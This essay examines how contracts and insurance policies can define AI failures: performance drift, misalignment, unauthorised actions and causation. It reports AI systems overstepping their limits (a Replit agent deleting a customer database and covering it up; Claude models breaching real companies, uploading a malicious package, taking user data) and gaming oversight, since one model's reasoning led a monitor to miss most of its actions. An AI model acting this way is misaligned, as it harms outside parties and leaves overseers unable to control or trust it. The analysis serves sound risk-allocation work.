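In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the update on a Friday and began restoring the previous version the following Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that tests before release generally looked good and that a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy.

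A clause based on accuracy might have missed this decline, and one based on customer satisfaction might have recorded an improvement. OpenAI thinks one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The retailer would have a similar problem with an assistant that agreed with every customer who felt entitled to a refund, because those customers would rate it highly.

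Short declines can also disappear in a monthly average. If accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent for four days out of thirty, the monthly average is still 93.7 per cent. The specimen clause for the refund assistant pays when 93 per cent or fewer of 400 conversations pass, so it would pay in only about one such month in three.

Later in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of answers from several of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, dates one fault from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults in all: a routing error that affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, a misconfigured server, and a bug in a compiler, the software that translates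 programs into instructions for a chip.

Anthropic blamed the worse answers on infrastructure alone, so a customer that had insisted on a fixed model version could still have received them. A contract therefore has to define *f* as the whole service, including the servers.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the faults went unnoticed internally for too long. The retailer would probably not have detected them sooner with a monthly sample. If a fault affects 2 per cent of a month's conversations and halves accuracy in them, overall accuracy falls only from 95 to about 94 per cent. The specimen clause would trigger a payment in fewer than a quarter of such months.

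A contract could instead accept a provider's published incident report as proof. This would be cheap, but providers would then lose money by reporting honestly, so they would probably publish fewer and vaguer reports. Some reports are already vague when first published. In the first notice of *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it was investigating "a potential issue", which could have meant slow answers or wrong ones.

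In spring 2026 Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, got worse for about a month. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the tool's default reasoning effort to make it faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep responses short, which hurt the quality of the code. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. The changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, so the quality customers got from the same model depended on how they accessed it.

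The March reduction was a deliberate trade of quality for speed, the deletion was a mistake, and the April instruction was deliberate but had an effect Anthropic did not expect. If a contract assigns responsibility to whoever made the change, Anthropic is responsible for all three, whatever its reasons. Users could have turned the reasoning effort back up, but most kept the default, so the contract should count a new default as the supplier's change even if the customer can reverse it.

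The size of the decline depended heavily on how it was measured. In one of Anthropic's tests, the April instruction caused a 3 per cent drop. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in code quality, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). The 3 per cent covers only one of the changes, so the figures do not contradict each other. But if a contract promised "no material decline", each side would cite the figure that supported its case.

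Nolan also reports that customers complained for weeks and that Anthropic at first implied nothing was wrong. Anthropic denies that it lacked transparency. Before the company explained the problem, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun editing code sooner and researching it less. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account does not verify all of her claims but fits the symptoms closely. A retailer with similar logs could show that its assistant had changed, even if the supplier had not yet admitted it.

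Sometimes the way customers use a product has changed as well. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding tool, Codex, in October 2025 and found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and one bug affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, and more of their sessions ran so long that Codex had to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which lowers accuracy.

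Longer sessions are a change in P(*X*), but OpenAI's summarising feature had encouraged them, so it is unclear who made the change. A contract could avoid the argument by stating the conditions under which the guarantee applies, such as a maximum conversation length.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

Customers can reduce surprises by contracting for one dated version of a model, a practice called version pinning. The product's name is not enough because different versions can share it. In August 2026, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at the same time, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguished them by month of release.

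Pinning works only while the supplier keeps the pinned version running. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. In August it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but it now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, so a developer that started testing promptly may have tested a model OpenAI no longer recommends.

OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. But in October it gave three months' notice for versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and listed no reason. ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice when OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company had withdrawn the model once before and brought it back, partly because some users preferred its warmth. A replacement can be worse for some customers even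 if it scores higher on most tests.

"Decline over time" is a poor description of a forced replacement, because the old version never got worse and the new one has no past performance to decline from. An insurer could also argue that the system it insured no longer exists. The developer is better placed than the retailer to bear this risk, because it chose the model's supplier and receives the notice. It should test the replacement on the old questions before switching, and the old score should remain the baseline unless both parties agree to a new one.

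The baseline records can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which customers used to test models, to shut down on 30 November 2026. A retailer that kept its only copy of the test there would have had to move it before that date.

### A clause that separates the causes

For the refund assistant, a drift clause might read:

> The baseline is 95 per cent, measured on 1 March with the model version, instructions and documents in the schedule. An independent reviewer will keep the 400 test questions and their answers. Each month the reviewer will rerun the questions and grade 400 live conversations. The developer will give 30 days' notice of any new model version and will test it first, but may return to an earlier tested version immediately. The developer bears losses from changes that it or its suppliers make. The retailer bears losses from changes to its policies until two days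 after it sends the developer the new text.

The date matters because a baseline that moves can hide a slow decline. If the contract compared each month with the month before, an assistant could fall from 95 to 89 per cent in a year, losing only half a percentage point each month, without one alarming result. Resetting the baseline at each annual renewal has the same weakness. A fixed baseline does not detect a fall from 99 back to 95 per cent, but the retailer still gets what it was promised.

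The test questions should include both refunds the assistant should grant and refunds it should refuse. Otherwise they will repeat the mistake of the test that used only prime numbers. Some questions should come from customers who are insistent and wrong, to check whether the assistant has become too agreeable.

The notice period has an exception for emergencies. When an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI restored the earlier version within days. A strict 30-day notice rule would have kept the sycophantic version running for another month.

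The clause adds a frozen test to the live sample because a low live score does not show what went wrong. Apart from chance, the frozen score changes only if the assistant does, so it cannot detect a new returns policy or a new sort of question. With both, the reviewer can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time, as in this invented example from a bad December:

| Test | Score | What explains the fall from the row above |
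|---|---|---|
| Baseline from March | 95% | |
| Old questions, old returns policy | 93% | The assistant changed |
| Old questions, current returns policy | 89% | The correct answers changed |
| Live questions, current returns policy | 84% | Customers asked different things |

Of the 11 points lost, the developer would be responsible for two and the retailer, because of its new policy, for four. The clause does not assign the other five, so the retailer would bear them unless it had insurance. An insurer could cover those five without also paying for the effects of either company's changes.

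The reviewer has to give the assistant the old returns page when testing it under the old policy. Otherwise, an assistant that has correctly learned the new rules would lose marks for applying them.

The split is approximate. With 400 questions, chance alone could account for the first two points. The causes can also combine. If a new model is worse only at the questions customers began asking in December, the table lists the fall as due to customers, although the old model would have handled those questions. Running the old model on the December questions would reveal this, provided the supplier had not shut it down.

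### The retailer shortens its returns window

On 1 June the retailer cuts its returns window from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the assistant. The assistant handles 10,000 refund conversations a month, and 800 of them concern purchases between 15 and 30 days old. Until now it has correctly granted 760 of those refunds and wrongly refused 40. Under the new policy the 760 grants are mistakes and the 40 refusals happen to be correct, so its accuracy across all 10,000 conversations falls from 95 to about 88 per cent.

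The frozen test uses the old returns page, so it would still give a score of about 95 per cent, and a reviewer who relied on it alone would report no drift. The live sample would show the fall.

Suppose the retailer sends the new policy to the developer on 10 June, and the developer finishes updating the assistant at the end of 18 June. If wrongful refunds occur at an even rate, the assistant has issued 456 by then, costing $54,720 at $120 each. Under the drift clause, the retailer bears the cost of the first twelve days, which is $36,480. The developer had until the end of 12 June to update the assistant, so it owes $18,240 for the six days after that. The parties need only two dates to calculate this split, one from an email and one from the assistant's change log.

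The earlier specimen clause would have produced a different result. It judges answers by the returns policy in force that day, and it replaces only conversations affected by the retailer's changes to the assistant's instructions. A new returns policy is arguably not such a change. Average accuracy for June would be about 91 per cent, so the developer would have roughly a 95 per cent chance of owing the $20,000 credit. The chance would have been more than half even if the developer had updated the assistant the day it received the new policy.

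As with the earlier 400 refunds, Armilla's policy would pay nothing, because no customer would sue. If the retailer had instead extended the window from 14 days to 30, the assistant would have refused valid refunds, and customters might have sued. The assistant would also have performed worse than before, so the retailer could have a claim under a policy that covers any decline over time, even though the retailer caused the decline by failing to pass on its new refund rules. To avoid paying, an insurer would need an exclusion for changes the policyholder makes, and would have to prove that such a change, rather than a model update in the same month, had caused the refusals.

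## Misalignment and unauthorised action

An AI assistant can also cost a business money without its performance declining. Suppose the retailer lets its assistant give unhappy customers a goodwill credit of up to $50, and instructs it to keep complaints below 1 per cent of conversations. In one month the assistant gives 3,000 customers $50 each. Complaints fall from 2,000 to 600, so at most 1,400 of the credits prevented a complaint. The retailer has spent $150,000, although every answer was true, the assistant met its target, and its performance did not drift.

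Researchers would probably call this misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the relevant people intended because of what the system pursues. A contract that used the word would have to specify who those people are, and a claimant would have to prove that the behaviour resulted from what the system was pursuing.

### Whose intentions count

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, write about systems "aligned with our goals", which does not settle whose goals count when people disagree. A system can do exactly what its user wants and still be dangerous to everyone else, and they also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

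*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misalignment by reference to the developer's intentions. It divides the risks from AI into four areas. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm that its developer did not intend. Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes such harm, and a mistake occurs when it does so unknowingly. Structural risks come from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault. The areas overlap, so one incident can belong to several.

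A developer deciding how to train its models can sensibly judge them against its own intentions, but the retailer's contract also involves other people. The table shows whether the assistant departs from each group's intentions in four cases, with consumer law as a rough guide to what the public wants.

| Case | Developer | Retailer | Customer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives needless credits to keep complaints down | Probably | Yes | No | No |
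| Avoids mentioning cash refunds, as the retailer instructed | Depends on its rules for retailers | No | Yes | Probably |
| Mentions cash refunds, against the retailer's instructions | Depends on its rules for retailers | Yes | No | No |
| Refunds a customer who lies about a damaged parcel | Probably | Yes | No | Probably |

In the second case, the retailer has told the assistant to offer store credit and to mention cash only if the customer asks. If the developer's rules forbid that instruction, Shah and colleagues would presumably class it as misuse, with the retailer as the user. If the rules allow it, the instruction is neither misuse nor misalignment, though the customers have lost just as much.

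The third case is a problem for any warranty based on the retailer's intentions, because the developer would owe compensation for an assistant that told customers the truth. A contract could avoid this by ranking the sources of instruction, with the law first, then the developer's published rules, then the retailer's instructions, then the customer's requests.

Even one company may have more than one intention. The retailer wanted few complaints and low spending, but it wrote down only the target for complaints. In a dispute, it would say that it never meant to spend $150,000, and the developer would point to the written target.

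Shah and colleagues' more precise definition refers to harm for reasons "that the system designers would not endorse". This covers behaviour that nobody anticipated. But a court would have to work out what a company would have endorsed, and the company would give its answer only after it had lost money.

Shah and colleagues identify two sources of misalignment. One is specification gaming, in which a flawed specification rewards behaviour its designers did not want. In one of their invented examples, a coding system is rewarded for how many of its changes go live, so it learns to get changes accepted instead of writing good code. The needless credits look similar, but Shah and colleagues are describing the specification used to design the system, whereas the retailer wrote the complaints target after buying the assistant. The developer could answer that the assistant pursued the target the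 retailer set.

The other source is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces unwanted results in new situations. Suppose the customers in the assistant's training conversations were satisfied whenever it followed the returns policy. It might have learned to satisfy customers rather than to follow the policy, and the two goals would lead to the same behaviour until a customer demanded a refund he was not owed. In that case, the developer would find it harder to blame the retailer.

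### What the system knew

DeepMind's scheme separates misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly, to include anything the system could in principle predict from information in the model or its training, even if it cannot put that information into words. They call a cause the system could predict in this way an intrinsic reason, while an extrinsic reason lies in surroundings that nobody told the system about. If an assistant jokes about death to a user at a funeral and had no way of knowing about the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

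In this broad sense, misalignment covers much more than the word suggests. Shah and colleagues' examples include a lending system that rejects too many applicants from minority groups, and a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user thinks. An insurer that excluded "misalignment" in this sense might also exclude discrimination claims. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would count as both drift and misalignment, so a policy that covered one and excluded the other would contradict itself.

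The distinction is also expensive to apply. In 100 of the retailer's 400 wrongful refunds, the model misread the correct returns page. If the model's internal activity contained the right answer, those refunds might be misalignments; otherwise, they would be mistakes. Shah and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes find out by training a probe, a small program that reads specific information from a model's internal activity. The retailer has no access to that activity, and few experts would charge less than the $12,000 at stake to examine it.

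Shah and colleagues group risks by the measures that would reduce them, such as better information for mistakes and closer oversight for misalignment. They were not trying to decide who should pay, so the research is not at fault if its categories don't settle that question.

### The deleted database at Replit

*Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2025) reports that in 2025 an AI agent on the coding platform Replit destroyed all the data in a customer's database and then tried to cover up the deletion. An agent is an AI system that carries out actions as well as producing text. The paper quotes a description of the deletion as a "catastrophic error in judgment", which sounds like a mistake, but the attempted cover-up sounds like misalignment.

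Whether the deletion was a mistake or something closer to misalignment depends on whether anything in the agent's instructions or surroundings showed that the database was in live use. The agent's false account afterwards does not settle the question, because a model can also misreport its own work through ordinary hallucination. The false account matters to the customer mainly because it delays discovery, and the delay can cost more than the deletion if backups expire in the meantime.

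Under a contract based on permissions, deciding whether an agent had failed would require only the list of what it was allowed to do and the log of what it did. If the list did not include deleting databases, an agent that deleted one would have exceeded its permissions, regardless of what it knew.

The customer might have trouble claiming on an ordinary insurance policy. Kenneally compared seven common types of policy with 15 kinds of AI risk and found that actions AI systems take on their own were among the largest gaps in cover. Insurers rarely cover these actions unless there was also a clear security failure. For example, a cyber policy would probably pay if a hacker stole an agent's password and deleted a database, but it might not if the agent deleted the database using its own valid password. The findings rest on expert judgement because there were too few claims to study. Some insurers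 have since begun to sell cover for agents.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. Each test required the model to find secret information on a fictional company's computer. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company, was misconfigured and left it connected.

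Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and called the behaviour misaligned because the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. They had dismissed or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and had kept trying to complete the task even when this could do harm.

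In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program on a public software repository and later entered a real company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and they rated 79 per cent of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

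Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 was then more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but about as likely to go ahead. It gave up its original route only after an unambiguous message that the target was live, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name was nearly identical to the fictional company's. It then downloaded users' data and deleted an account. In replays, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time when Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, but always conceded that it had none when asked who had given it.

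The other two models showed some restraint. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, although it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software. The model then entered an outside system.

Anthropic found that the models pursued only the exercise they had been given and did not try to hide their actions, so "misaligned" here does not mean that they had secret aims. Under DeepMind's distinction, Mythos 5 is the clearer case of misalignment because it had the evidence available. Opus 4.7's conduct is closer to a mistake because none of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack, though it could have stopped to check.

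Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environment had been properly cut off from the internet. But a model can also take unauthorised actions without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again acted without authorisation.

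The change of diagnosis shows the risk of basing a trigger on what a model believed. Anthropic had the full records and could rerun the models and examine their internal activity. It still regretted relying in July on what Claude said it believed, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The retailer would have only its logs, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

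A claim based on the developer's own conduct might be easier to prove. Anthropic disclosed that the final training of Mythos 5 left out some exercises meant to teach models appropriate limits, a decision it now considers a mistake. A customer could cite that decision as evidence that Anthropic failed to take reasonable care, without proving anything about the model's beliefs.

### What the market uses instead

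Public descriptions of AI insurance tend to avoid the word "misalignment". The Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI* lists algorithmic errors, model drift and hallucinations. Armilla's first liability policy depended on a measured baseline rather than anyone's intentions. Kenneally recommends that insurers require "alignment procedures" as a precaution by the policyholder, not as a trigger for payment. An individually negotiated policy could still use the word "misalignment".

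Fortune reported the July 2025 launch of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) under the headline *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025). The company's standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, uses more measured language. Its requirements, reproduced in AIUC's July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, mention misuse but not misalignment. One requirement is to prevent agents from "performing actions beyond intended scope and authorized privileges". Others are to restrict the tools an agent can use and to have outside experts test those restrictions at least every three months.

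The standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them optional, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article published by a certified company. They also cover privacy, security, harmful outputs, hallucination and record-keeping. A certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every quarter.

Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as an agent, which one to certify, and which tools and data to include. If the developer certified an assistant that only answers questions, the retailer could not assume the certificate covered the version that issues refunds. AIUC did propose a definition to the Financial Stability Board for its glossary, under which an agent pursues a goal set from outside and can select and carry out actions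 with some autonomy.

Zeltser also describes a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The vendor chooses the auditor who examines its controls. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is a real incentive, though its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear.

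The voice-AI company ElevenLabs said it was the first to have an insurance policy for voice agents backed by this certification. It wrote that businesses could now insure agents "just like any other employee", and gave the example of an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. The announcement does not state what triggers payment, the limit or the exclusions.

ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category, but not how many they passed. By the rule of three, even a perfect score in one category would rule out only failure rates above about 0.7 per cent. The tests simulate attacks, so ordinary customers would probably cause fewer failures. But an assistant with 100,000 conversations a month could still fail hundreds of times without contradicting the result. Limebear writes that certified companies receive a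 full breakdown of their results, which a buyer could ask to see.

Certification is therefore evidence that somebody tested the controls, but it does not define failure. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular customer has configured its system properly.

### California's "critical safety incident"

Legislators have had to define serious AI failures too. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Act, lists four kinds:

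- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

The last is closest to misalignment, and it is the only one that does not require actual harm. It refers to the developer's controls, which are easier to identify than the developer's intentions. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and deception in a test designed to produce it does not count. A party would also have to prove the deception, which Anthropic could not firmly establish for Mythos 5 even with access to the model.

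Under the Act, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have behaved in one of several listed ways, such as evading the control of "its frontier developer or user". DeepMind's definition of misalignment leaves out the user. Another listed behaviour is acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which raises the question of whether a machine can intend anything.

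It is also unclear which losses count towards the financial threshold. The Act defines property as "tangible or intangible property", and the definition has no exception for a fall in a company's share value, although a California Assembly committee analysis lists one.

The Replit deletion and Anthropic's incidents probably would not qualify, because nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Such a high threshold is reasonable for deciding when to alert a state emergency office, but an insurance policy that used it would never pay the retailer anything.

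### A clause based on permissions

For the refund assistant, an unauthorised-action clause might read:

> The assistant may answer customers' questions, read the order a customer asks about, issue one refund per order of up to $500 to the card that paid, and give each customer one goodwill credit of up to $50. Any other action is unauthorised, whatever instruction or reasoning led to it. For each unauthorised action in the transaction log, the developer will repay the retailer's loss and pay a further $500. If the action was possible only because the retailer gave the assistant access beyond this list, the parties will share the loss equally and the developer will not owe the $500.

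The clause forbids every action it does not permit, because a list of forbidden actions would always be incomplete. Anthropic's tests show what can happen when nobody specifies limits.

It also does not depend on the assistant's reasons, so the parties need only the log. AIUC likewise recommends relying on records of what an agent did, which tools it used and who approved its actions, and treating its stated reasoning as unverified. Anthropic's experience supports this. One of its automated monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

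The permissions refer to amounts and cards, not to the returns policy. If the assistant could issue only "refunds that the returns policy allows", each of the 400 wrongful refunds would be an unauthorised action. The developer would owe $48,000 for the refunds plus $200,000 in fixed payments, and the agreed error rate would have no effect. The limit of one refund per order stops the assistant from splitting a $900 refund into two of $450.

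The last sentence applies when both sides contributed, as in the Anthropic tests. Suppose the retailer accidentally connects the assistant to its supplier payment system, and the assistant pays a false invoice for $60,000. Each side would bear $30,000. An equal split is arbitrary, but it is cheaper than arguing over percentages. If the assistant had damaged an outside company instead, as Claude did, the retailer would also need an indemnity covering that company's claim.

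A model may not follow a written limit. In replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to leave alone any system not named in its task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The refund tool should therefore reject any payment above $500, so that the limit does not depend on the model following an instruction. If the software enforces permissions well, however, the clause will pay out less often, because most of the remaining losses will come from actions the assistant was allowed to take.

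The $150,000 in goodwill credits is one such loss. Each credit was within the $50 limit, so the developer would owe nothing. The retailer could add a daily limit of $1,000 on all goodwill credits, so that only $30,000 would be authorised in a 30-day month. If the software failed to enforce that limit, the developer would have to repay the other $120,000 and pay $500 for each of the 2,400 excess credits, or another $1.2 million.

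The fixed payment is even harder to justify when a breach does no harm. Suppose the assistant sends 300 customers a month refunds they are owed, but to cards that have replaced the ones they paid with. The retailer loses nothing, yet the developer owes $150,000. AIUC's proposed definition of an "AI incident" has a similar problem, since it includes any unauthorised action to which AI materially contributed, even one that causes no loss.

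The parties could drop the fixed payment and compensate only actual losses, but then the developer would owe nothing if the assistant opened 2,000 strangers' orders and nobody could show any damage. A better compromise is to keep a fixed payment for a short list of serious breaches, such as reading other customers' records, and charge it once per incident. The developer would report other breaches that cause no harm, without paying for them.

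The retailer might instead widen the permission to let the assistant send refunds to any card. That would eliminate the 300 harmless breaches, but a thief who got into a customer's account could then have refunds sent to his own card. The retailer would bear that loss, because the assistant would have acted within its permissions.

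## Causation: when a loss arises out of AI

A claimant has to show both that an AI system failed and that the failure is connected to the loss. Contracts describe that connection in different ways, so two insurers who agree on every fact can reach opposite results because one policy uses "caused by" and the other uses "arising out of".

Suppose the retailer recalls an electric heater with faulty wiring, and a customer emails to ask whether she can keep using hers. The assistant drafts a reply that wrongly says the recall does not apply to her model, and an employee approves it without checking. The customer relies on the reply, and a month later the wiring starts a fire that does $40,000 of damage to her kitchen. She sues the retailer, which claims on its insurance.

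### How close the connection has to be

Hamilton's exclusion has the loosest wording in use. It applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" generative AI, as Policyholder Pulse reports. Read literally, "in any way involving" does not require AI to have caused anything.

"Arising out of" requires some causal connection, but American courts read the phrase broadly and do not insist on direct causation, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). Even a claim only tangentially related to AI could therefore fall within an exclusion.

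States differ on how close a connection "arise out of" requires. In Utica v. American Indemnity (2004), the Texas Supreme Court took the phrase to mean that the loss would not have happened without the event. Florida's highest court requires more than coincidence but less than proximate cause. A California appeal court required only a "minimal causal connection or incidental relationship", but in that case the broad reading favoured cover. Courts that read exclusions narrowly may require a closer connection.

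"Attributable to" usually appears in a list beside "arising out of", so it rarely decides a case alone. It arguably requires a slightly closer connection than "arising out of", because people attribute a loss to what explains it, not to everything connected with it.

Under the but-for test, an event is a cause of a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. The assistant's mistake meets this test if the customer would have unplugged the heater had the assistant told her the truth. Her decision to buy a heater also meets it, so the test does not identify which causes matter.

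By default, English insurance law requires proximate cause, though a policy can change this. *Revisiting Concurrent Causation and Principles in English Insurance Law* equates the term with "legal cause", as opposed to factual cause. A proximate cause need not be the most recent one, but it must have brought about the loss with a sufficient degree of inevitability, a formula that Mondaq's *Court of Appeal applies Wayne Tank principle* takes from recent English cases.

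The table changes the part that AI played in the fire. It assumes that the program meets the policy's definition of AI.

| AI's part in the fire | "In any way involving" | "Arising out of" | But-for cause | Proximate cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: the assistant writes the false reply | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the truth would have stopped her | Disputable |
| Tool: the employee writes the false reply and the assistant corrects its spelling | Yes | Disputable | No | No |
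| Product: AI software inside the heater makes it overheat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Background: an AI mail filter sends her question to a careless employee instead of a careful one | Yes | Disputable | Yes | No |

The mail filter is a but-for cause of the loss because the careful employee would have checked the model number. Few people would blame the filter, yet a court that equates "arising out of" with but-for causation might have to apply the exclusion.

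According to SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, courts will probably have to decide whether AI systems are products, professional services or informational content. The answer could determine which of the retailer's policies applies.

### Exclusions that do not require a failure

An Insurance Services Office form for product liability policies excludes injury or damage "arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'". The form does not mention the use of AI, an error or a failure. Suppose a policyholder's AI assistant correctly explains how to descale a kettle, and a customer scalds herself while following the instructions. The insurer could still argue that her injury arose out of generative AI.

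The broadest of the office's three forms also applies to personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, as Big “I” explains. General liability policies do not normally cover a customer's purely financial loss, so these exclusions would not affect a dispute over a wrong refund, but they could cost the retailer $40,000 after the fire.

The employee's approval may not preserve the retailer's cover. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the example of an error in an AI-assisted drawing that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer may argue that the loss arose out of generative AI even if staff reviewed and approved the drawing. This is a broker's prediction of what insurers will argue, given as a warning to clients, not a court ruling. The retailer would reply that its employee's job was to catch such errors, and that careless checking is an ordinary business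 risk.

The "absolute exclusion" that Hopkins showed the Lloyd's forum is much broader. It removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Lyons describes how a miscalibrated AI vision system on a production line could pass an entire run of defective products. If the heater's manufacturer used such a system, the exclusion might apply to the fire even if the retailer used no AI.

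The specimen then lists excluded circumstances, including a policyholder's failure to detect someone else's AI-generated content, inadequate staff training about AI, and any product or service "incorporating" AI. It also excludes promises "actually or allegedly made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent", which describes Moffatt's claim against Air Canada almost exactly. Because an allegation is enough, a company could have to pay for its own defence even if the customer invented the chatbot's promise.

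In the heater case, the retailer could argue that no chatbot made a promise because an employee sent the reply. This probably would not help, because the chatbot wording is only one example of an excluded use, and using AI to draft the reply was another. The retailer would have a better argument if the promise came from an old chatbot that only follows a script. That program may not meet the specimen's definition of AI, and an example introduced by "including" should not extend the exclusion to something that isn't AI.

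Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* advises policyholders to negotiate to remove phrases such as "arising out of" and to ask for exceptions for incidental AI use. The retailer might propose an exclusion for losses "caused by a false statement that an AI system generated and no person reviewed". The insurer would then have to cover the fire, but might refuse to cover an assistant that talks to customers unsupervised.

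### Coalition's narrower link

The cyber insurer Coalition (2024) uses a narrower causal link in an endorsement that adds cover. It extends the definition of a security failure or data breach to events in which AI "caused a failure of computer systems' security".

This requires two causal links, from AI to the security failure and from the security failure to the loss. 3VB's *Insurance contract law causation* (2023) describes a similar structure in English policies that cover a sequence of events. The policyholder must show that the events happened in the specified order, and then that they caused its loss.

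The heater claim fails at the first step because the assistant's false answer did not breach anyone's security. By contrast, Coalition's *How AI risk is covered* lists attacks that trick an assistant into revealing customers' data as covered under its breach response insurance, alongside ordinary attacks through unpatched software. The company describes its approach as "outcome-based", meaning the kind of loss matters more than the technology behind it.

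Coalition also extended its payment fraud cover to fraudulent instructions sent through deepfakes or other AI. Under this cover, AI only has to be the criminal's tool, so if an employee pays a false invoice after a call that uses a cloned voice, nobody has to decide whether the software or the criminal caused the loss.

Courts have yet to settle much of this, and Lyons was still writing about "coming coverage fights" in December 2026. In one large pending dispute, Google and the insurer AIG disagree over cover for thousands of lawsuits about social media's harm to minors. Santiago (2026), in *Google steers social media coverage dispute with AIG to California*, reports that a Delaware court paused AIG's case in favour of one that Google had filed in California 16 days earlier. That dispute does not concern an AI exclusion, but parties to one that does may also race to file, because states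 differ so much in how they read "arising out of".

An insurer may have to pay defence costs even if its policy has a strong AI exclusion. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* notes that insurers may have to defend lawsuits that combine AI and non-AI allegations. The heater customer, for example, could sue over both the assistant's reply and the retailer's failure to post her a recall notice.

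### A pandemic, a wax tank and a wartime bomb

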